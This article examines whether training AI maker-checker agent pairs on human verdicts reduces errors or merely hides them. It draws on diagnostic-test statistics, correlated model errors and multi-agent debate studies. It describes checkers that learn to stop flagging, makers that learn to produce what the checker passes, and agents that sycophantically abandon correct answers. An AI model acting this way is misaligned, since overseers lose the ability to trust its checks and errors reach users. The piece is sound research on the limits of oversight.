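# Does training AI agents on adjudicated disagreements fix errors or hide them?

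## What is a maker–checker pair, and how do its disputes become training data?

In a maker–checker pair, one party produces a piece of work and another examines it before it takes effect. Banks have long used this arrangement with their staff, and software companies now use it with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out whole tasks with little step-by-step direction. The maker agent produces an answer, a code change, a payment or a label. The checker agent either passes the work or raises a flag to say that something in it is wrong. A flag opens a dispute, which a human adjudicator settles by upholding or overruling the flag.

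Each verdict leaves a record of a piece of work, an objection to it, and a person's decision on whether the objection was right. Somebody had to settle the dispute anyway, so keeping the record takes almost no extra effort, and these records are an obvious set of examples to train the agents on.

GitHub, a company that hosts software code, runs a pair of this kind. Its Copilot cloud agent writes code changes and submits them as pull requests, which others can read and comment on before anyone merges them. Another product, Copilot code review, reads pull requests and comments on the lines where it finds a fault. GitHub (2026) announced in August that the reviewer would now give the cloud agent's pull requests a full review, where automatic requests had earlier produced only a limited one. The same release lets a person who closes one of the reviewer's comments pick a reason: "Addressed", "Won't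 fix" or "Incorrect". GitHub says this feedback helps improve the product but doesn't explain how. "Addressed" is close to an upheld flag, and "Incorrect" is an overruled one. "Won't fix" is harder to classify because the developer may think the comment is true but not worth acting on, so anyone who builds a training set from these choices has to decide what it counts as.

### Where the arrangement comes from

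In a bank, one employee enters a transaction and a different employee authorises it. The Basel Core Principles, the bank supervision standard published by the Bank for International Settlements, list this "four-eyes principle" among the controls that supervisors should require, which they define as segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson brought the idea into computer security with a model of data integrity for commercial systems. Under the Clark–Wilson model, users may change protected data only through certified procedures, and the person who certifies a procedure may not run it. *Adversarial Code Review* (Galstian, 2026), a guide from the coding-tool vendor Augment Code, traces the use of a second AI agent for code review back to these controls.

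The US government's catalogue of security controls also includes separation of duties, which is meant to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion" (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, *NIST 800-53 AC-5*). Fraud then takes two people, and the protection fails if they conspire. Between AI agents, the control can fail without any conspiracy. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. A model in both roles may well miss the same bug twice.

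Maker–checker pairs are also used outside coding. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) reports that fixed rules plus a language-model checker lowered agents' high-severity errors by 5.0 to 7.3 percentage points compared with permissions alone, depending on which agent the analysis left out. That figure is the combined effect of the rules and the checker. In one set-up, the agent and its checker were the same model, Gemma-4-31B. Replacing the checker with Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed high-severity errors by -2.1 points (95% confidence interval -10.0 to 5.9), which is too uncertain to show whether using a different model as the checker helps.

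Most builders of agents don't use a checker. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) examines fifty entries in a public library of "loops", reusable specifications that give an agent a goal, a check and a stopping rule. Only 18% separated maker from checker, and 78% ran a single agent. This is one person's reading of one catalogue, so it is weak evidence about large companies. Cost may be part of the explanation. An average review costs $15 to $25, according to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the manual for its reviewing product.

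### Reviewing an answer, or answering again

A checker can read the maker's work and look for faults (a review design), or do the same task without seeing the maker's answer (a comparison design). In a comparison design, a dispute opens when the two answers differ.

Code checkers generally review the maker's program instead of writing their own, because two correct programs can look nothing alike and a difference between them is little evidence of an error. Reviewing can also take less computation than writing. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught a large share of known severe issues with a small fraction of the tokens (the word fragments that models process) that the generator had used. The drawback is that the checker starts from the maker's version of the problem, so Galstian advises showing the checker only the change and the review criteria, without the conversation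 that led to the change, and preferably using a model from another family.

Comparing outputs suits labels and short answers. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two AI judges checked AI tutors for sycophancy, the habit of giving way to a student to please them. The judges disagreed on 530 cases. The researchers reviewed all of them and labelled 520 as sycophantic and 10 as acceptable. They also reviewed a random sample of 100 cases on which the judges agreed, and overturned 10 that both judges had passed. If they had reviewed only the disputes, those 10 wrong labels would have stayed in the data.

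*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) used more human review. Two models assigned tags, a third model (GPT-6 Astra) adjudicated where they differed, and humans then validated every assignment, including the 217 sets of tags that had matched from the start. Humans can then catch errors that both models made, but they lose most of the labour saved by reviewing only disputes.

The design also affects what can be learned from a verdict. In a review design, an upheld flag establishes that the work is wrong but may leave someone else to write the right version. In a comparison design, the adjudicator often picks one of two finished answers, so the verdict includes the correct one. However, comparison misses the error when both agents get a yes/no question wrong, because they give the same answer and no dispute opens. When there are many ways to be wrong, two mistaken agents will often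 give different answers, and the comparison exposes them.

### The four outcomes

Whatever the design, each piece of work ends in one of four places.

| | Checker passes it | Checker flags it |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is correct** | Correct and passed: no dispute | False alarm: the adjudicator should overrule |
| **Work is wrong** | Silent error: no dispute | Caught error: the adjudicator should uphold |

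The adjudicator sees only the work that the reviewer flags. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's cloud agent wrote entirely by itself. The other 64% received no flag and therefore no verdict, even if they contained errors.

Three rates describe a checker, but a team can calculate only one of them from the verdicts alone. That rate is flag precision, the share of flags that point to a real error, and the calculation depends on the adjudicator being right. Checker recall is the share of the maker's errors that the checker flags, so calculating it requires the number of silent errors, which is unknown. The false alarm rate is the share of correct work that the checker flags. The total amount of correct work is also unknown, because the work the checker passed includes silent errors.

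People do see some of the work that the checker passes. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* explains that its reviewer never approves a pull request and that a human still has to, so a developer may notice what the reviewer missed. But it also reports that code output per Anthropic engineer grew 200% in a year, and that customers say many pull requests are skimmed rather than read closely. Users also find bugs after release. Developers and users therefore provide some information about silent errors, but less than verdicts do, and more slowly.

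### How a model learns from a verdict

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how probable each possible next word is. Training adjusts these weights, and fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with a desired output, and training makes outputs like it more probable.

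Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, without example answers. Each output gets a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward can come from a person, a software test, or a reward model, which is another model that imitates human ratings.

A preference pair is a third kind of training data: two outputs for the same input, with a mark on the better one. Wong, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *A Note on Code Quality Score*, used such pairs to train a code reviewer at Meta, by a method called direct preference optimization. Training lowers this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

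$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

For a code change $x$, the term $g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ measures how much more probable a remark $y$ has become during this stage of training. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a remark, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it gave before this stage began. The "winner" $y_w$ and the "loser" $y_l$ are, in Meta's case, a correct and an incorrect remark about the change. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from its starting point, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula's value falls when the winner gains more probability, relative to the start, than the loser does. Code changes that yielded no pair do not appear in the formula. Training still alters the model's behaviour on them, because the same weights handle every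 input, and nobody has checked in which direction.

### Four routes from verdict to agent

The most direct way to use a dispute is to correct the maker. If a flag is upheld, a team can fine-tune the maker on the repaired version or make a preference pair that ranks the repair above the original. If the flag is overruled, the original work becomes a good example. A team can also skip the human and use the checker's flags as the maker's reward. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same checker to train the maker and to review work for developers, because a check used in training should catch as many mistakes as possible and may be over-sensitive, whereas developers soon ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

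Verdicts can also be used to train the checker, by rewarding it for each upheld flag and penalising it for each overruled one. Each finding from Anthropic's reviewer has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the company collects the counts after the merge to tune the reviewer. A review with no findings therefore gets no rating. Meta used human feedback less directly. Wong and colleagues first fine-tuned their reviewer on 5,000 code changes with comments from human reviewers. For the next stage they wanted people to compare pairs of reviews, but developers were less willing to do that. So they trained a judge model on the limited developer feedback they had and used it to score the reviewer's remarks from 0 to 10, which produced 8,400 preference pairs. Any bias in that small amount of feedback would carry over into the pairs.

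Another option is to leave the checker unchanged and filter its output. *Distilling Desired Comments for Enhanced Code Review with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a small classifier that takes a code change and a review comment and predicts whether the comment will lead to a fix, so that the system can drop weak comments before anyone reads them. Meta's reviewer has a similar stage, in which a second model scores each issue and the system hides those below a threshold from the developer. A filter may remove many false alarms, but it cannot recover an error that the checker missed, and it can create a new silent error each time it drops a correct flag.

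The last route turns verdicts into written rules in an agent's instructions, without changing any weights. Bugbot, a code reviewer from the company Cursor, gained this ability in April 2026. According to Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*, it turns feedback into candidate rules, promotes those that gather support and disables those that stop being useful. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, counts more than 44,000 rules and lists three sources for them: downvotes on Bugbot's comments, developers' replies to them, and human reviewers' remarks on problems that Bugbot missed. The third source is the most interesting because it comes from outside the disputes.

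Rules have the advantage that a person can read and delete them. A single rule can also affect both agents. Anthropic's reviewer takes instructions from two files, one for reviews only and one, CLAUDE.md, that the company's coding agent also reads for all its other work. If a team puts a mistaken rule in CLAUDE.md, the maker may follow it and the checker may then treat the result as correct.

### Fewer errors or fewer objections

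Suppose a team trains on several months of verdicts in one of these ways, and the number of disputes halves. On the hopeful reading, the agents disagree less because the maker has stopped making the errors that adjudicators confirmed, and the checker has stopped raising the false alarms that they rejected.

On the other reading, the agents agree more because the checker has stopped objecting, and errors go through. The training data left out silent errors, so training penalised the checker for every overruled flag but never for an error it missed. Passing doubtful work became the safe choice. Training also pushed the maker towards work that the checker passes, whether or not it is correct. Both readings can be true of the same system, on different kinds of work, and either way the adjudicator's queue gets shorter. The number of silent errors falls on the hopeful reading and stays level or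 grows on the other, but the verdicts don't show how many there are.

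## What can a falling rate of disagreement mean?

Disputes can become rarer because the maker improves or because the checker objects less often. They can also become rarer because the maker avoids the kinds of mistake its checker used to notice but still makes other kinds. In the example below, the number of errors that reach users differs by up to a factor of four between these outcomes.

### The arithmetic of flags

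Let $e$ be the maker's error rate, the share of its work that is wrong. Let $r$ be the checker's recall and $f$ its false alarm rate. Suppose that each piece of work is either right or wrong, and that the adjudicator always decides correctly. Neither assumption quite holds in practice, but both make the verdicts more informative than they really are, so careless humans can't be the cause of any trouble that remains.

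Flags come from two places. A share $e$ of the work is wrong, and the checker flags a share $r$ of that, which gives $er$. The other $1-e$ is correct, and the checker flags a share $f$ of it by mistake, which gives $(1-e)f$. Together:

$$\text{flag rate} = er + (1-e)f$$

The checker passes whatever wrong work it doesn't flag:

$$\text{silent error rate} = e(1-r)$$

Flag precision is the first part of the flag rate divided by the whole, $er / [er + (1-e)f]$.

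If somebody repairs the work after every upheld flag, only silent errors remain in the finished output. The silent error rate then measures the errors that reach users, while the flag rate measures the adjudicator's workload. A more observant checker has a higher $r$, which raises the flag rate and lowers the silent error rate, so an improvement can produce more disputes. The false alarm rate appears only in the first formula, so a change in it affects the adjudicator's workload but not the silent error rate.

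### Three ways to shorten the queue

In a hypothetical team, agents handle 10,000 items a month. At the start, the maker gets 10% of them wrong, and the checker catches 70% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct work. The team then trains the agents on its verdicts, and disputes fall. In case A, the maker's errors of every kind have halved. In case B, the maker is unchanged, but the checker disputes fewer items. In case C, the maker has stopped making half of the errors that the checker used to catch, but still makes all the others.

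| | Start | A: maker improves evenly | B: checker goes quiet | C: maker drops only caught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's error rate | 10% | 5% | 10% | 6.5% |
| Checker recall | 70% | 70% | 40% | 54% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Caught errors | 700 | 350 | 400 | 350 |
| False alarms | 450 | 475 | 90 | 468 |
| All flags | 1,150 | 825 | 490 | 818 |
| Flag precision | 61% | 42% | 82% | 43% |
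| Silent errors | 300 | 150 | 600 | 300 |

In Case A, the desired result, disputes fall by 28% and silent errors by half. Flag precision also falls, from 61% to 42%, even though the checker is as good as before, because there are fewer real errors to find and slightly more correct work to flag by mistake. An adjudicator who now overrules most flags could reasonably but mistakenly conclude that the checker has got worse.

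Doctors know this effect from screening. *Screening Tests To Detect Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections* (2002), a guideline from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives the example of a test that detects 85% of infections and returns a false positive for 1% of uninfected people. If 10% of 10,000 patients are infected, the test gives 850 correct positives and 90 false ones, so 90% of positive results are correct. If only 2% are infected, it gives 170 correct positives and 98 false ones, so 63% of positive results are correct.

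Case B looks best to the adjudicator because disputes fall by 57% and four in five flags are now upheld, but silent errors double to 600. A team that chose its checker by flag precision would prefer this one to the checker in case A, which lets through a quarter as many errors. In case B, the adjudicator handles 660 fewer disputes a month, and 300 more errors get through. That trade is reasonable in some settings, perhaps for formatting slips in internal documents, but it is hard to imagine a bank accepting it for payments.

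In case C the maker does improve, since its errors fall from 1,000 to 650. But without the training, the checker would have caught all 350 of those errors and someone would have repaired them. The finished work therefore contains 300 errors both before and after the training. Users gain nothing, although the team has less adjudication and repair work to do.

The checker's recall also falls in case C, from 70% to 54%, although the checker hasn't changed. This is because recall also depends on which mistakes the maker makes. Suppose 700 of the maker's 1,000 original errors were of a kind the checker always recognises, and 300 were of a kind it never does. If the maker unlearns 350 of the first kind, the checker catches 350 of the remaining 650, or 54%. If the maker unlearned all 700, recall would fall to zero. All 485 of the checker's monthly flags would be false alarms, and the 300 silent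 errors would remain.

Cases A and C are the hardest to tell apart. They differ by about seven flags in 10,000 items, while chance alone would typically move the monthly count by about 27. Their flag precision differs by less than half a percentage point, yet C has twice as many silent errors as A.

### Two counts and three unknowns

More data would reduce the chance variation, but it would not settle what a falling rate of disagreement means. The verdicts supply two counts, the flags upheld and the flags overruled. As shares of all the work, these are $u = er$ and $v = (1-e)f$, where $e$ is the error rate, $r$ is the share of errors flagged and $f$ is the share of correct work flagged. These two equations have three unknowns, so any error rate $e$ from $u$ to $1-v$ fits the verdicts perfectly, with $r = u/e$ and $f = v/(1-e)$. The silent error rate, $e - u$, can therefore be anything from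 0 to $1-u-v$. This means the verdicts are compatible with anything from no errors in the work that the checker passed to errors in all of it.

For the pull requests of OpenAI's cloud agent, 36% of which drew a comment from the reviewer, the flags alone therefore allow any silent error rate from 0 to 64%. Common sense rules out the far end of that range. The plausible part is still wide, as the verdicts from case B illustrate. The adjudicator upheld 400 flags and overruled 90, and each of these rows would produce exactly those counts:

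| What happened | Maker's error rate | Checker recall | False alarm rate | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checker went quiet | 10% | 40% | 1.00% | 600 |
| The maker improved, and the checker learned to avoid false alarms | 5.7% | 70% | 0.95% | 171 |
| The checker now catches everything | 4% | 100% | 0.94% | 0 |

The middle row is what a hopeful team would believe after training both agents. Nothing in its verdicts would contradict it.

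Could the team compare two months instead? If recall and the false alarm rate stay constant from one month to the next, the second month adds two counts and only one new unknown, the maker's new error rate. Four equations then have four unknowns, and a solution exists:

$$e_2 = \frac{1 - v_1/v_2}{u_1/u_2 - v_1/v_2}, \qquad e_1 = \frac{u_1}{u_2}\,e_2$$

This method gives the correct error rates, 10% and 5%, for the start and case A. For the start and case C, it gives 7.2% and 3.6%, with a checker recall of 97%. The team would estimate that 11 silent errors remain, when there are 300. The method fails because it assumes constant recall, but recall changes in case C. It is fragile even in case A, because the result depends on the rise in false alarms from 450 to 475, and chance often produces differences of that size.

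So a team needs information from outside the disputes, such as a human check of some randomly chosen work that the checker passed.

### The same problem in medical testing

Makers of diagnostic tests ran into this difficulty long before anyone paired AI agents. To evaluate a new test, a company should compare it with a reference standard, the best available way to establish who has the disease. Reference standards are often slow, expensive or invasive, so the company compares its test with an older, imperfect one. When the two tests disagree about a patient, the company uses a third test, the resolver, to decide which result was right. It doesn't use the resolver on patients for whom the first two tests agree. Statisticians call this discrepant resolution or discrepant analysis.

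The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these tests, advises against using it to measure accuracy. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls it "just a more complicated wrong solution" and supports this with an example involving 220 people. The last two columns of the table below give the truth, which the company would not normally know.

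| New test | Older test | People | Have the condition | Don't have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests agree on 211 of the 220 people, or 95.9%. Both are wrong about seven of those 211, missing six patients and calling one healthy person positive. In the other nine cases, a perfect resolver would side with the new test eight times and with the older test once. Some investigators then correct the older test's results wherever the resolver contradicted them and recalculate agreement, which rises to 219 out of 220, or 99.5%.

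A company that calculated the new test's sensitivity from the corrected results would get a figure that is much too high. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test detects, the medical counterpart of checker recall. In the corrected results, 46 people appear to have the condition and the new test detected 45 of them, a sensitivity of 97.8%. In fact, 51 people have the condition and the new test detected 44 of them, which is 86.3%. The calculation leaves out the six patients whom both tests missed and counts the healthy person whom both called positive as a correct detection.

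The rise in agreement is not evidence of accuracy either, because the procedure can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. As the FDA points out, replacing the resolver with a coin flip would also raise agreement. On average, the coin would side with the new test in half of the nine disputes, bringing apparent agreement to about 98%. A maker and a checker trained on careless verdicts could likewise agree more often, and the fall in disputes would look like an improvement in accuracy.

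Resolving the disputes still does some good. The older test gave 15 wrong results, and the perfect resolver corrected eight of them, which is a good result for nine extra tests if the aim is to clean up labels. But the other seven errors are all in cases where the two tests agree, so further disputes between them won't reveal those errors. If the tests were AI agents, and the older one learned the resolver's answers on the nine disputed cases without changing its other answers, it would agree with the new one 99.5% of the time and still be wrong about seven people.

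The FDA also sets out what a team may conclude from resolved disputes. If a reference standard resolves them, the team can tell which of the two tests is right more often, but not by how much. If anything less than a reference standard resolves them, the team learns little or nothing usable about the new test. This second limit also applies when a third language model settles disputes between two others, unless someone has established that the third model is much more reliable. Statistical models that estimate accuracy without a reference standard have a related weakness, because different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different answers. The two-month calculation above would have the same weakness.

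Agreement can also rise just because the mix of cases has changed. The guidance includes a hypothetical example with the same two tests and four times as many healthy people. Each test performs exactly as before on healthy people and on patients, yet overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%, because the tests agree more often on healthy people. Meanwhile, the share of the older test's positives that the new test confirms drops from 90.9% to 76.8%. A month of easier tasks could likewise raise agreement between a maker and a checker. The maker would make fewer mistakes, disputes would fall, and the team might credit its training instead of the easier tasks.

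### The quarrel over discrepant analysis

In the 1990s, companies were introducing chlamydia tests that copy the bacterium's genetic material until there is enough to detect. They were usually compared with cell culture, which seldom gives a false positive but misses many infections. A more sensitive test finds some of those missed infections, but a plain comparison with culture counts each one as a false positive. The method addressed this problem by retesting patients who had tested positive only on the new test, which seemed fair.

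Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, argued that the resulting estimates are too high, even when a perfect test resolves the disputes, and that nobody should use the technique to evaluate a test. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, calculated the size of this bias. It usually made the new test look better than it was, by an amount that depended on the accuracy of all three tests and on the share of abnormal specimens. When that share was low, sensitivity was among the figures most affected.

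The authorities largely accepted the critics' argument. In 2002 the CDC described the procedure as "strongly contested by statisticians and clinical epidemiologists" and summarised the performance of chlamydia and gonorrhoea tests using studies that had avoided it. Some later studies investigate disagreements but exclude the outcomes from their main performance figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, on a test for infected joints, reports what retesting found but calculates the panel's performance from the original results. Other studies still use the older procedure. In *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting*, researchers evaluating a chlamydia test in Fiji retested only the samples on which their test and an established one disagreed, and treated the majority of the three results as correct.

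The defenders of discrepant analysis had a better case than this outcome suggests, because they only needed the method to be less biased than the alternative, which was to treat culture as always correct. For chlamydia tests, *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* found that the method's error in estimating specificity (the share of uninfected people whom a test correctly calls negative) was small, and generally smaller than the error from relying on culture alone. But the accuracy of the method's sensitivity estimate depended critically on whether culture ever gave false positives.

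Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, partly supported both sides. They cited a hypothetical test that detects 98% of cases but appears to detect only 67.1% when an imperfect reference is treated as the truth. An upward correction to such a figure could well bring it closer to reality. They concluded that resolved estimates are always higher than unresolved ones, but that either may be closer to the truth. They also showed why resolving disputes can't remove the bias. The bias depends on four numbers: the cases the older test missed but the new test found, the cases both missed, the older test's false positives that the new test rejected, and the false positives they shared. Even a perfect resolver, applied to every dispute, reveals only the first and third, where the tests differ.

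A later comparison favoured the defenders for cases where the tests err independently. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derived formulas for the error of several methods and tried them on values typical of infectious disease. In their main setting, 10% of people have the condition, and the new test correctly classifies 90% of people with it and 90% of people without it. The older test and the resolver each detect 60% of cases and give false positives in 5% of healthy people. When errors were independent, discrepant analysis came closest to the truth in most of the variations they tried, overstating sensitivity by roughly 2 to 5 percentage points. For the main setting, where the new test's true sensitivity is 90%, the formulas give 94% by discrepant analysis and 56% by plain comparison with the older test.

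The condition is that the two tests' errors are independent, and in the FDA's example they aren't. Of the 51 patients, the new test missed seven and the older test missed 11. If the errors had been independent, both tests would have missed the same one or two patients, but they both missed the same six. Because of this overlap, plain comparison put the new test's sensitivity at 90.9%, less than five percentage points from the truth, while discrepant analysis was off by almost 12. The FDA and the defenders disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how often two tests fail on the same person. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* examines screening trials that give people one test after another, and it lists the chance that both tests miss the same case as one of three factors that determine the size of the bias.

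In the setting of Subtil and colleagues, the new test and the older one disagree on 168 people in 1,000 if their errors are independent. Their silent errors include four infected people whom both tests miss. If each test's accuracy stays the same but the older test also misses every infection that the new one misses, disagreements fall to 156 and the number of infected people whom both miss rises from four to ten.

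## Why do a maker and a checker agree on wrong answers?

The two diagnostic tests in the FDA's example missed the same six patients without influencing each other. AI agents can fail together in that way too, but they can also read each other's work and change their answers. So even before any training on verdicts, a maker and a checker can agree on a wrong answer for two reasons. Their errors may be correlated, meaning they make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. Or one agent may conform, adopting the other's answer without a good reason.

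The agents' answers before any contact show why they agreed on a wrong one. If both started with the same wrong answer, their errors are correlated and there was never a dispute. If one started with the right answer and gave it up, there was a dispute, but it ended before the adjudicator saw it. This comparison works only when both agents first answer independently. When a checker reads the maker's code and passes a bug, it may have been unable to see the bug or been persuaded by the maker's explanation, and the record looks the same either way.

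### Shared mistakes without contact

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard from the model-hosting site Hugging Face had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models answering 14,042.

Overall agreement would reveal little, because two good models agree mostly by both being right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong:

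$$\text{agreement when both are wrong} = \frac{\text{questions where both chose the same wrong option}}{\text{questions where both were wrong}}$$

A Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time. The Hugging Face questions have between three and ten options, mostly ten, so the chance rate is 12.7%. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same answer an average of 60% of the time on Helm and 42.3% on Hugging Face. Nearly all pairs of models exceeded the chance rate.

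These figures matter most in a comparison design, where a dispute opens only if the two answers differ. Suppose a maker and a checker both fail on the same 50 questions out of 1,000. If each chose at random from three wrong options, about 17 of the 50 would be silent errors, meaning both gave the same wrong answer and no dispute opened. At Helm's average rate of agreement, 30 would be silent.

But random choice is a weak baseline. Many questions have one wrong option that is far more tempting than the others, so some of the agreement above chance comes from the questions and would appear between any two test-takers. The team's errors go undetected whatever the cause, but the cause matters to anyone who wants to know whether a different checker would help.

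Kim and colleagues also used regression to find out which pairs of models most often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Hugging Face, this agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models with the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On Helm, the difference for a shared developer was only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. With the developer held constant, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their shared errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models do. Comparing their answers therefore exposes a smaller share of the questions they both get wrong. They don't necessarily produce more silent errors in total, because they are both wrong on fewer questions.

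Some pairs of models were practically duplicates. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two are related, so a team that used one to check the other would have thought it was getting an independent opinion.

Using the same data, Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each developer as a judge and marked the other models' answers as correct when they matched the judge's. Judges underrated more accurate models, because they marked a right answer as wrong whenever they had missed the question. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because shared mistakes counted as correct. For the same reason, a team that estimates its maker's accuracy from how often a stronger checker agrees with it will get a figure that is too high.

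### Shared blind spots in code review

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested a setup closer to a real maker–checker pair than multiple-choice questions are. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems and then review each other's drafts and their own. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run any code, and wrote the final program. Hidden tests determined whether the draft and the final program were correct.

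| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts | Fixed | Still wrong | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 | 26 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 33 | 21 | 12 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failures, so a model that checks its own work doesn't repeat all its mistakes. Reading a finished draft is a different task from writing one. Claude fixed more of those failures, but it was the better programmer, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a different reviewer from that of a stronger one.

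Both reviewers fixed only three of Claude's ten failures. The sample is small, and the other seven may not all be silent errors, since a reviewer may have noticed some bugs that it couldn't repair. Still, the result fits the idea that a strong maker's remaining errors are hard for any checker. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's 106 correct programs. If it had flagged problems instead of rewriting the code, an adjudicator could have overruled it in those cases.

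### Which models fail differently

Shared developers and architectures aren't the only causes of correlated errors, so a team can't rule these errors out by choosing models that differ in both. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared failure from the way models write. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used two measures of how much each pair of models differed.

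One measure compares the meanings of the responses. The other uses file compression, which shortens a text by exploiting its repeated patterns. Two responses that follow similar patterns compress well when joined together. Let $J$ be the compressed length of the joined text, and let $S$ and $L$ be the compressed lengths of the two separate responses, with $S$ the smaller and $L$ the larger. The distance is then:

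$$\text{compression distance} = \frac{J - S}{L}$$

A value near 0 means the second response adds almost nothing new. Part of this distance only reflects how often each character occurs, so Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation on scrambled versions of the responses and used the result to remove that part.

They then gave the same models ten benchmarks and scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. For each question, the chance baseline was the rate at which the other 36 models, when wrong, chose the same answer as one another. This is stricter than assuming random picks, because a tempting wrong option raises the baseline, so agreement on it doesn't count as a special link between two models. A score of 0 means the pair gave the same wrong answer no more often than this baseline predicts, and 1 is the maximum.

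Difference in meaning barely predicted the score, which averaged 0.141 for the pairs with the most similar meanings and 0.139 for the most different. By the compression measure, the score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. The rank correlation between compression distance and shared failure was -0.216 (95% interval -0.309 to -0.122) after adjusting for the models' capability and for differences in meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Pairs that differed more by this measure therefore tended to share fewer failures, but the link was weak, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than the baseline predicts. A checker from another model family is likely to be only a partial remedy.

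### When one agent gives way

Most experiments on conformity between agents use debates. Several agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers, and answer again, often for several rounds. The agents have equal roles, unlike a maker and a checker, but the pressure to agree is similar.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, ran such debates with two or three agents built on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. Their main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, covers the debates that open with a disagreement in which at least one agent has the right answer:

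$$\text{disagreement collapse rate} = \frac{\text{such debates that do not end with everyone on the right answer}}{\text{all such debates}}$$

The negative agreement rate measures how often an agent abandons a correct answer from one round to the next while the agents disagree.

In two-agent debates, the collapse rate was 55–63% on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, and 80–86% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Those figures include debates that ended with the agents still disagreeing. In a maker–checker system, these disagreements would go to the adjudicator, who can still find the right answer. Only the debates that ended in agreement on a wrong answer would become silent errors, so the collapse rate overstates the danger for such a system. When a third model judged the debate and picked one of the two answers, the rate fell to 36–46%, and every collapse in that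 setup meant a wrong final answer.

Yao and colleagues blame sycophancy. They had GPT-5-mini read the debates and rate from 0 to 100 how far each agent was echoing the others, and this rating correlated strongly with the negative agreement rate (r = 0.902). Part of that correlation probably comes from how the two are measured, because an agent that switches to another's answer tends to raise both numbers. In another experiment, which gives stronger evidence, they instructed agents to behave at one of eight levels between a "troublemaker", who reasons independently and is willing to disagree, and a "peacemaker", who puts harmony first. Debates in which every agent was highly agreeable generally had the worst results. The best combinations often paired a peacemaker with a troublemaker, although two troublemakers did best in CommonsenseQA debates between Qwen and Llama. The best and worst combinations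 differed in accuracy by at most 5.9 percentage points.

Two agents debating without a judge did no better than the best single model on MMLU-Pro and lost 1.3 to 4.5 points on CommonsenseQA. Three agents gained 2.3 to 6.5 points on MMLU-Pro. Some of that gain may come from voting, since two agents can outvote a mistaken third, which isn't possible with only a maker and a checker.

### Second thoughts and random variation

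An agent that changes its answer after reading another's might have changed it anyway. Language models often give different answers to the same question, and a request to reconsider can be enough to shift them. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases per condition.

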